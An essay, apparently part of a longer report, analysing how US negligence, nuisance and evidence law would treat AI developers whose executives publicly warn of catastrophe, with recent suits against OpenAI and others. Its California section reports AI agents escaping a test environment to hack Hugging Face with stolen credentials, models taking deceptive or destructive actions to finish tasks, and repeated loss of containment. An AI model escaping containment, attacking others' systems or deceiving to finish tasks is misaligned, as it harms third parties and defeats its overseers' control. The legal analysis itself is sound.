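Tort law gives some of these moral duties legal force. It lets victims of wrongful harm sue for compensation or a court order. Its most general branch, negligence, makes people and companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury of a kind the law recognizes. A developer's public statements about catastrophe help them a great deal in proving some of these elements but hardly help with others.

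American courts can apply negligence to AI without new legislation. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide for developers and policymakers, explains how the ordinary rules apply to large-scale harm from AI. In the most thorough recent treatment, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use it for some AI harms and other rules for the rest. There is no single federal standard, and Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects courts in different places to reach inconsistent results.

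### Duty

Duty is usually the easiest element of negligence to prove. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, presumes a duty of care whenever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm (Stapleton, 2009). Victims don't need a contract with the company that harmed them. According to the legal site Lawfare, a company owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, which for a risk of extinction means everyone alive.

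A developer that has publicly warned of a 10% risk can hardly call harm to strangers unforeseeable. It would probably still owe them a duty of care even if it argued that the figure describes risk from the whole industry and that its own work makes the world safer. A surgeon, for example, has to operate carefully even though she improves her patients' chances of survival.

The duty has gaps. Negligence law protects people against bodily injury and property damage much more readily than against purely financial or emotional harm. If an AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan thinks the developer would owe the customer no duty under current doctrine. Many victims of a purely financial cyberattack, however costly, might have no negligence claim either. Judges can also exclude whole categories of claims on policy grounds. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers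 needn't check whether their customers have driver's licenses.

### Breach and the Hand formula

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable person would in its position. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In January 1944 a tug's crew readjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour. Soon afterward the barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours before it broke loose, and he later made up an excuse for his absence.

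The barge's owner wanted the tug companies to pay for the sinking, so the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

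Hand didn't put any numbers into his formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbor where crews were constantly moving barges. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose that the example developer could spend $5 billion on better security and longer testing, and that this would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, from 10% to 9.9999%. The loss is $8 quadrillion, so the expected saving is

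0.000001 × $8,000,000,000,000,000 = $8 billion

That is more than $5 billion, so under the formula the developer would be negligent if it did not spend the money. The formula does not use the 10%, so a developer that put the risk at 1% would get the same answer if the precaution reduced the risk by the same amount. A high stated probability matters indirectly, because it suggests a lot of risk is left to remove.

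### Does the formula give any guidance?

With a loss this large, almost any safety measure passes the test. Spending all $500 billion of the company's assets would be justified if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by slightly more than 1 in 16,000. In *The Black Hole Case*, a study of lawsuits against a particle accelerator, Johnson (2009) concludes that the cost-benefit formula "blows up" when the alleged harm is the end of the world.

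The result also depends on differences in risk reduction that nobody can measure. The $5 billion precaution passes if it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 1.6 million. At 1 in 10 million, it would save only $800 million in expected harm and fail. No expert witness could tell a jury which figure is closer to the truth. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that courts can hardly ever quantify the probability or the injury.

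The burden includes harm to other people as well as the company's money. Suppose the precaution also delays by a month an AI that would prevent 1% of the world's deaths. About 50,000 people would die because of the delay. At the same $1 million a life, that adds $50 billion to B, and the formula no longer requires the precaution. If the precaution instead cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, it would save $80 billion and the formula would require it again, so a lawyer who can choose the assumptions can get either answer.

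Defenders reply that courts don't need to do the multiplication. Richard Posner, the judge who did most to popularize the formula, conceded that it was more useful for analyzing cases than for calculating their outcomes. Section 3 of the Restatement, which H2O's *Breach of Duty* reprints, lists the same considerations without algebra: the likelihood and severity of the foreseeable harm, and the burden of preventing it. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

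The formula can also rank precautions even when the probabilities are rough. A $50 million measure that cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 buys a thousand times as much safety per dollar as the $5 billion measure, so a developer that skipped the cheaper one would have a hard time defending itself. It is also not obviously wrong that a company that may be endangering everyone should spend billions on safety. These replies work well for cheap measures but help much less in deciding whether a developer should stop altogether, because the burden of stopping is also enormous and estimates of it are mostly guesswork.

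### Whose probability counts

For P, a court would use the likelihood that a reasonable person in the developer's position would have foreseen, rather than simply inserting the developer's own estimate. A company can therefore be negligent even if its leaders sincerely believe there is no danger, much as it could still have an evidence-relative moral duty. If its leaders say 10% when the evidence would lead a reasonable expert to say 1%, the company doesn't have to act as if 10% were correct.

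Special knowledge raises the standard, however. Under section 12 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, courts consider any knowledge and skills that a defendant has beyond those of most people. If a geologist leading a hike recognizes the signs of a coming landslide, she has to turn back, even though an ordinary guide who missed them could have walked on without being careless. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same idea to a "reasonable AI developer", held to the standard of a prudent expert. It adds that a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses can be used to prove what the company knew.

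The evidence behind a stated probability may therefore matter more in court than the number. In February 2025, as Ramakrishnan notes, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In June 2026 it reported that one of its models had reached that point. A jury could connect these findings to specific precautions, such as blocking certain answers or restricting who can use the model. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% shows that he was worried, but a jury couldn't tell from it what Anthropic should have done differently on a particular day.

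Because knowing about a danger raises the standard of care, a company may be tempted not to look for one. Makers of toxic substances have long had this incentive. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI, where regulators do less to make companies test their products. Failing to investigate can itself be negligent, but the plaintiff would then have to show what an investigation would have found.

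### What other companies do

A developer might defend itself by showing that it was as careful as its competitors. Courts accept industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defense. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning in time, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Four other tugs had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, some after receiving an earlier, milder forecast.

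Most tug owners at the time didn't supply radios and left crews to bring their own. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, still held the tugs' owner responsible. He reasoned that a whole trade might be too slow to adopt a new device, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

So if every frontier developer left out a precaution that reasonable care required, all of them would be negligent, and competitive pressure would be a poor excuse. The case also shows that one careful company can raise the standard for the others, because the captains who took shelter helped to prove what a prudent captain would have done. After Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, a rival that released a similar model without safeguards could not easily argue that waiting was unheard of.

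Custom would count for more if courts treated AI developers as a profession. Legal scholars including Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have suggested a standard of care modeled on medical malpractice, where what other doctors do usually determines whether a doctor was negligent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), however, Washington's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple test for glaucoma, although doctors didn't routinely test people of that age. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and their customs are only a few years old. If courts deferred to those customs, the companies would largely be setting their own legal standard.

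### Can it be negligent to build the model at all?

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence covers how carefully a company does something, not whether it should do it. He thinks that if a model develops a dangerous behavior that current science can't predict or prevent, a court can't identify a precaution the company failed to take. Weil therefore favors strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

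Ramakrishnan replies that a company can always take the precaution of not releasing the model. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

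Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument, and it counts against a developer that states a 10% risk and admits that it doesn't know how to control superintelligence. If the developer told a jury that nobody could have made the model safer, it would be conceding that it knew of the danger and went ahead. But judges may refuse to let a jury find an entire industry negligent. The Restatement allows them to weigh wider social concerns, and to find no duty, when a plaintiff claims that merely manufacturing a product is negligent. A claim about one model with a known dangerous ability would have a better chance than a claim about frontier AI in general.

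Negligence law can also apply to models that a company never releases. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. A negligence claim does not require the sale of a product, so a company that fails to contain a model during testing can be liable to the people the model harms.

Plaintiffs may still struggle to prove what went wrong. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, calls proof of negligence an impossible burden when the companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about what plaintiffs can uncover through a lawsuit, but he would also let a jury infer carelessness solely from the fact that a model did something that would be a serious crime for a person. Courts already allow such inferences under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks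 for itself"), for instance when a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby.

### Causation when several companies build AI

A plaintiff has to show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. Suppose a developer skipped a round of safety tests and its model later helped someone attack a power grid. The victims would have to prove that the tests would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it or hold the model back. Weil expects such claims to fail often, because even developers understand little of how their models work internally.

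Courts have relaxed the rules for proving causation in similar situations. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors had told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. Nobody could prove that the extra dose had caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Under this reasoning, a developer that had warned about attacks on infrastructure and then left out a safeguard against them would find it difficult to call such an attack a coincidence. It also couldn't escape liability just because a criminal carried out the attack, if the danger of criminal misuse was what made the safeguard necessary.

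Causation is harder to prove when nobody knows whose AI was involved. Suppose the example developer is responsible for 0.1 percentage points of a 10% industry risk. If a catastrophe happened and there was no other evidence, the chance that this developer's contribution had made the difference would be 0.1 ÷ 10, or 1%. A plaintiff normally has to show a chance of more than 50%. If every developer were in the same position, the victims would recover nothing, even though somebody had caused the harm.

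California's Supreme Court dealt with a problem like this in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, and years later some of their daughters developed cancer. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters couldn't discover which had supplied their mothers. The court allowed them to sue the manufacturers for damages in proportion to each company's market share. Under this rule, a developer with a 1% market share would owe $10 billion of the $1 trillion loss from a million deaths.

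Market share is a poor measure of the risk each AI developer adds, though. DES was the same drug whoever made it, while a small company that released a dangerous model with few safeguards could add more risk than a much larger competitor. A fairer method would divide the damages according to each developer's contribution to the risk, but that would require estimates nobody has published.

How a company releases a model also affects whether victims can trace the harm. When customers use a model on the company's servers, the company can keep records that trace the harm to its model. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works), anyone can run a copy elsewhere without leaving such records. Ramakrishnan points out that companies therefore benefit from choosing the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this benefit, because a jury can treat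 an unjustifiably risky release as a breach.

### When there is no injury, or nobody left to sue

A person can't normally recover damages in negligence just because someone exposed them to a risk. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railroad had exposed a pipefitter to asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. He had no symptoms but feared he would get cancer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that, under the federal law on railroad workers' injuries, he couldn't recover damages for his distress unless he developed symptoms. Some states let people claim the cost of medical checkups after a dangerous exposure, but checkups can't give early warning of an AI catastrophe.

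Negligence law is narrower here than Oberdiek's account of how imposing a risk can wrong people. If a developer ran a 10% risk of killing everyone and no harm resulted, it would owe nothing in a negligence suit to the people it endangered.

If an AI developer caused human extinction, it would owe no damages for the largest loss in the Hand formula, because no plaintiffs or courts would remain. A developer that cared only about liability would therefore spend nothing specifically to prevent extinction, though it might still guard against smaller disasters whose survivors could sue.

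This limit helps explain why Ramakrishnan doesn't think lawsuits are enough. In 2024 he wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". His 2026 article still defends negligence over the alternatives, but concludes that independent experts or officials urgently need the legal power to check, before anyone is hurt, how developers investigate and reduce risks.

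### Going to court before the harm

Courts can also act before a harm occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The most relevant precedents come from nuisance law. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as the use of clean water or safe roads. State officials can sue to stop one. A private citizen usually has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, which would be nearly impossible with a risk to all of humanity. A claim over a nuisance that hasn't happened yet is called *anticipatory nuisance*, and plaintiffs typically have to prove that the harm is highly probable.

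Courts sometimes stop a dangerous activity before it has hurt anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a hazardous-waste landfill and remove the waste, although the site had a state permit and hadn't yet poisoned anyone. The majority found that harm was highly probable, as the usual test requires. Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is very serious. A 10% chance of extinction would fail the usual test but could easily meet Ryan's.

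Public nuisance claims over products have had mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. A developer's public warnings could help prove that kind of knowledge. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it would not extend public nuisance to making and selling lawful products.

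Courts have already faced a few requests to prevent the end of the world. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva, critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, which runs the collider, has legal immunity in Switzerland and France. In Hawaii, a federal judge dismissed a suit against the U.S. Department of Energy, *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), for lack of jurisdiction. When Johnson wrote about these cases in 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was dangerous. An appeals court later rejected the Hawaii suit too, holding that a speculative fear of future harm isn't an injury.

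An AI case would begin with better evidence than a case against the collider, because some of the warnings about AI come from the people building it. CERN's physicists said that the collider was safe, and the warnings came mainly from outsiders. A judge would therefore find it harder to dismiss the danger from AI as a crank's fantasy. Johnson also suggests that judges who can't evaluate the science themselves examine whether the theory behind a safety assurance might be defective, and whether the experts who gave it were careless, credulous or biased. A court could ask the same questions about a developer's safety report, starting with whether the company's financial interest in releasing the model biased its experts.

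Even so, an injunction against frontier AI as a whole is very unlikely. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. An order against one company would also leave the risk from other companies in place, and could increase it if a less careful rival took the lead. A state attorney general would have a stronger case for delaying a particular model if the company's own tests showed that it could help novices make a biological weapon and that its safeguards didn't work. The judge could lift the order once the company had fixed the safeguards.

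## How a company's own warnings count against it in court

If a developer predicts a disaster and later causes one, the victims' lawyers can usually use the prediction as evidence against the developer. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as evidence that what it says is true, because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. But a party doesn't need to cross-examine itself, so Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) lets a litigant use an opponent's own statements against it.

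### Whose words count as the company's

A company's own publications, such as a share prospectus, count as its statements. So do statements by anyone it has authorized to speak on the subject. An employee's statement counts even without authorization if it concerns a matter within the scope of the job and was made while the employee still held that job. The statement can be an opinion, and the speaker needs no firsthand knowledge, so a guess about the future can qualify.

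Dario Amodei's 25% easily meets this test in a case against Anthropic, since he gave the figure as its chief executive. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% probably meets it too, because he leads Anthropic's alignment research and the chance that a misaligned AI kills people is clearly part of that job. His words "I personally think" would help Anthropic argue that the company held no such view, but they wouldn't keep the post out of evidence. Jacob Coxon's post is a closer case because he used it to resign, and a court would have to decide whether he still worked for Anthropic when he published it. None of these statements would count as an admission by a competitor such as Google.

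The main AI safety cases are now in state courts, which have their own rules. Florida's rule on employees' statements resembles the federal one. California's is narrower and generally admits a statement only if the company authorized the employee to speak for it, which in practice means senior people. Hubinger's post might therefore be admissible against Anthropic in a federal court but not in a state court in San Francisco.

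Lawyers can often avoid the hearsay rule. Amodei's estimate isn't hearsay if they offer it to show that he was aware of a danger, rather than to prove that the risk was 25%. Most plaintiffs would want to use it to show awareness.

A judge can still exclude a statement under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling tool makes an error and a patient dies. The belief of the developer's chief executive that AI could end humanity has no bearing on the error, but it could easily turn a jury against the company. If terrorists had instead used the company's model to make a biological weapon, a warning about that misuse would be among the most relevant evidence in the case.

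### When knowledge turns carelessness into recklessness

A company can be negligent without knowing about a danger, but recklessness usually requires knowledge. Under section 2 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a person is reckless if they know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position, and if the burden of a precaution is so slight compared with the risk that failing to take it shows indifference.

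The two precautions from the discussion of the Hand formula show the difference. The $5 billion measure would have prevented expected harm of 1.6 times its cost, so a jury could easily see skipping it as an honest misjudgment. The $50 million measure would have prevented expected harm of 1,600 times its cost, so the developer's leaders would look indifferent if they knew about it and declined it.

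Recklessness can lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. In California a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been at fault. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove what such people knew, and an executive who discusses the danger in interviews gives them part of that proof.

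The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). In May 1972, Lily Gray was driving a six-month-old Ford Pinto on a California freeway when it stalled. Another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. Gray died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned but survived. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could leak in a rear-end collision at about 20 miles an hour. According to the evidence at trial, changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe at well over 30. An internal Ford document recommended delaying some of the improvements until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

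The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount. The appeals court found that the jury could infer a conscious disregard for safety, because Ford's management had gone ahead with the design even though it knew the test results and knew that cheap fixes were available.

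The plaintiffs in the Ford Pinto case won with crash tests and other evidence about the car's fuel tank. Many people wrongly credit the "Pinto memo", which priced a human life at $200,000. As Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), Ford had prepared the memo for a federal regulator, it dealt with fires after rollovers in American cars generally, and the trial judge ruled it inadmissible as support for punitive damages. A stated probability of AI catastrophe is more like the memo than the crash tests, because it is a general estimate of risk rather than evidence of a defect in a particular product.

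### Extinction testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

A federal judge has kept predictions of extinction from a jury. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued his former partners for converting a charity into a business for their own gain. He called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert on the dangers of AI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on April 30, 2026 that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

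Musk's lawyer protested that these were scientifically accepted risks. The judge answered that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible", but she excluded the other testimony mainly because it wasn't relevant to the claims before her, which concerned a charitable trust. She told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. Her ruling therefore offers little guidance for a lawsuit over an injury caused by an AI.

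OpenAI had asked the judge to exclude Stuart Russell's testimony, in a motion that called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of a double standard because Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

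The charge is mostly fair. OpenAI could have argued only, and correctly, that the subject was irrelevant to a dispute about a charity, without ridiculing a view its own chief executive had endorsed. But there is a legal reason to treat Russell and Altman differently. An expert witness has to show that his opinion rests on reliable methods, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts could help to exclude such a forecast. A party's own statement doesn't have to pass that test, so a plaintiff who can't get Russell's estimate before a jury may still be able to use Altman's warnings.

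### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns harm to ChatGPT users and people around them, including suicides, a mass shooting at Florida State University and teenage addiction. But in a part headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them", the state turns to predictions of catastrophe.

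The state's complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also cites his later fears about AI that designs pathogens or hacks computers, and his private store of guns, gold and gas masks. It quotes a blog post in which he described how a superhuman AI might kill everyone while pursuing an unrelated goal. In its claim that ChatGPT is defectively designed, the state alleges that the defendants know it could cause "the extinction of humanity" and released it anyway.

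These quotations have weaknesses as evidence. Altman made the remark and wrote the post months before OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so he wasn't speaking as its employee. Both are admissible against him personally because they are his own statements, whatever job he held. To use them against OpenAI, the state would have to offer them as evidence of what its chief executive already believed when he took charge. The remark's wording is also uncertain. The Decoder's version has AI "sort of" leading to the end of the world, which sounds more like a joke. OpenAI could insist that the jury hear the whole passage.

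More importantly, Altman was talking about future superhuman machines. ChatGPT's release in 2022 didn't carry a serious risk of extinction by itself, and his fear that superhuman machines could cause extinction does little to prove he knew the chatbot might encourage a teenager to kill himself.

Other evidence in the complaint relates much more directly to the harm. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. The state also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of a later model, GPT-4o, to beat Google by a day, and compressed months of safety testing into one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them personally. According to the complaint, several people who died or suffered delusions had been using GPT-4o. If Florida proves all this, it will have shown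 that the company knew about a type of failure and decided not to take a precaution against it, much as the plaintiffs did in *Grimshaw*.

The same facts support the state's attempt to hold Altman personally liable. A chief executive isn't liable for a company's wrongs just because he runs it, but he can be liable for wrongs he takes part in. The state therefore stresses that he chose which features went ahead and approved the conduct at issue. It accuses him and OpenAI of gross negligence, which in Florida means conduct so careless that it amounts to conscious disregard for, or indifference to, other people's lives or safety. It also reserves the right to seek punitive damages on that claim. Florida normally requires a plaintiff to show a judge some supporting evidence before seeking them.

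OpenAI's public warnings complicate Florida's claim that the company failed to warn people, since the state itself quotes the chief executive warning of the end of the world. Florida can reply convincingly that a forecast about superintelligence doesn't help a family decide whether to let a child use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's advertisements told parents the product was safe for teenagers. But a company that had given specific, prominent warnings would have a real defense against this claim, so candor can also reduce liability.

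OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. By then Altman had spoken in favor of slowing down, and the state used that against him too. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" such an order and had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". But a person can support an industry-wide slowdown without agreeing to stop while competitors continue.

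The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida filed the motion and would resume once it had additional safeguards. Its defense on the merits is clearer in three private suits over the university shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argues in those suits that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information from it.

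### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

California's suit, filed on November 16, 2026, relies much more on what OpenAI knew about particular models. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

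According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

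To prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, California alleges that the company was aware its models could find new vulnerabilities and often took deceptive or destructive actions to finish a task. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during training and experiments. In the weeks before the attack, there were signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The state adds that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

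The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. California uses these warnings mainly to show why the case is urgent, and its legal claims don't depend on them.

OpenAI has a reasonable reply to the charge that it tested models it knew to be dangerous. A developer tests a model to find out how dangerous it is, and may have to remove the safeguards to see what the model can do. A laboratory that studies Ebola knows the virus is deadly, but does nothing wrong by studying it if it keeps the virus contained. The case will probably depend on how well OpenAI contained and monitored its tests. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the earlier warning signs. The company was probably careless if staff missed them, but it looks reckless if they saw the signs and carried on.

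OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the dates of those incidents will also matter. Incidents before the July attack would be strong evidence that the company knew its containment was weak. Any later ones wouldn't be evidence of what it knew in July, but they would support an order to change its practices now.

California is suing under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance for civil penalties, the surrender of profits from the risky practices, and an order changing how OpenAI works. It isn't asking for punitive damages and hasn't sued Altman. A judge normally decides such claims without a jury, so frightening quotations are less likely to distort the result. OpenAI hasn't yet had to answer the complaint in court. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state was singling the company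 out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. That may be true, but if the labs had identified the problem before July, his statement also suggests that OpenAI knew about it.

### How far a general forecast goes

In the case that depends most on executives' warnings, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court on November 12, 2026, to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI business from developing new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups rely on actual cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' acknowledgments that the technology could destroy humanity. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark and Amodei's 25%, according to Bot Mutiny. As of mid-November, no court had ruled and none of the companies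 had filed a response.

Amodei's figure helps these plaintiffs because it makes it hard for Anthropic to dismiss their fears as science fiction. But it is an estimate of the risk from the whole industry, and the plaintiffs want an order against specific companies, so they also need evidence of what each company is doing wrong.

Car manufacturers are in a similar position. They all know that tens of thousands of Americans will die on the roads next year, and a chief executive could say so on television without admitting to anything. Her statement wouldn't prove that she knew about a faulty brake in one model, the way a test report on that brake would.

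General knowledge is sometimes enough, however. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), California's Supreme Court allowed a claim for punitive damages against a drunk driver who had injured another motorist. He couldn't have known whom he would hit or where, but he knew that driving drunk is dangerous, had caused a serious accident that way before, and could have avoided the danger by not driving. A developer comes close to his position if it believes that models above a certain level of ability are likely to escape human control, has no working method of controlling them, and trains one anyway. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would then be more damaging than his percentage.

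The driver's choice was easier to condemn, though, because nobody benefits much from drunk driving. A developer would argue that its work has large benefits and that stopping would leave the field to less careful rivals. A jury might reject that argument but would find it harder to conclude that the developer was simply indifferent.

A forecast helps a plaintiff most when combined with evidence about a specific danger. Suppose a developer's chief executive warns that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The developer's testers then find that a new model gives novices real help, an engineer proposes a filter that would block most of it, and a manager rejects the filter because it would delay the launch by a week. The test result and the rejected filter would probably be enough to establish recklessness. The chief executive's warning would show that the company's leaders understood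 how serious the harm could be, and would make it harder for them to blame a junior manager. On its own, the warning would prove little except that the harm was foreseeable.

### The penalty on candor

If courts can use a company's warnings as evidence against it, the company has a reason not to issue them. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The nonprofits quoted Amodei in their complaint less than two weeks after Chakravorti's article appeared.

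In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi studied a similar problem by asking almost 500 jury-eligible adults to consider a car company whose vehicles had a defective electrical system. The defect caused fires that killed four people a year, and a safer design would have cost $16 million a year, or $400 for each of 40,000 cars. In some versions of the case, the company hadn't analyzed the costs and benefits of the safer design, while in others it had done so and decided the change wasn't worth making.

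The versions with an analysis also differed in the value the company placed on a life. One used $800,000, the amount courts had awarded each victim's family, which put the benefit of the safer design at $3.2 million. Another used $3 million, a figure from the federal agency that regulates car safety, which raised the benefit to $12 million. Both totals are below $16 million, so the company kept the old design in both versions.

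The mock jurors tended to punish the company more severely if it had done the analysis. They also imposed larger punitive damages when it had used the higher value of life, even though a company that values lives more highly will make more safety improvements. Viscusi attributed this to anchoring, with jurors who wanted to teach the company a lesson starting from its own number and choosing a higher one.

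The experiment is good evidence that people dislike seeing a company weigh lives against money, but weaker evidence about AI warnings. The participants read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial, and the company in the story had calculated that saving four lives a year wasn't worth the cost. A chief executive who says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe hasn't rejected a particular safety measure to save money. Jurors might give some credit to a company that warned people and then took precautions.

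Even so, a fairly small effect could be expensive. Suppose an AI accident causes $1 billion of compensable harm in Florida, which usually caps punitive damages at three times compensation. If the company's past warnings raised the chance of a maximum punitive award from 20% to 40%, its expected punitive damages would rise from $600 million to $1.2 billion. These percentages are invented, but a lawyer for the company who believed anything like them would advise executives to stop discussing extinction in interviews.

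Companies do respond to this pressure. In 2014 American regulators released a 2008 General Motors training presentation that told employees to avoid dozens of words when writing about safety problems, including "deathtrap" and "apocalyptic", and to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". By then GM had recalled millions of cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, and some of its employees had known about the switch for about a decade. Vague language makes it harder for plaintiffs' lawyers to build a case, but it can also keep a company's own managers from understanding a danger.

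A developer that discusses the danger frankly in private but says nothing in public can still have its words used against it, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Florida's complaint quotes the diary of OpenAI's president, a memo from its former chief scientist and an email to its board, none of them written for the public. That risk adds to the incentive developers already have under negligence law not to investigate the danger at all.

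### Protecting candor without excusing recklessness

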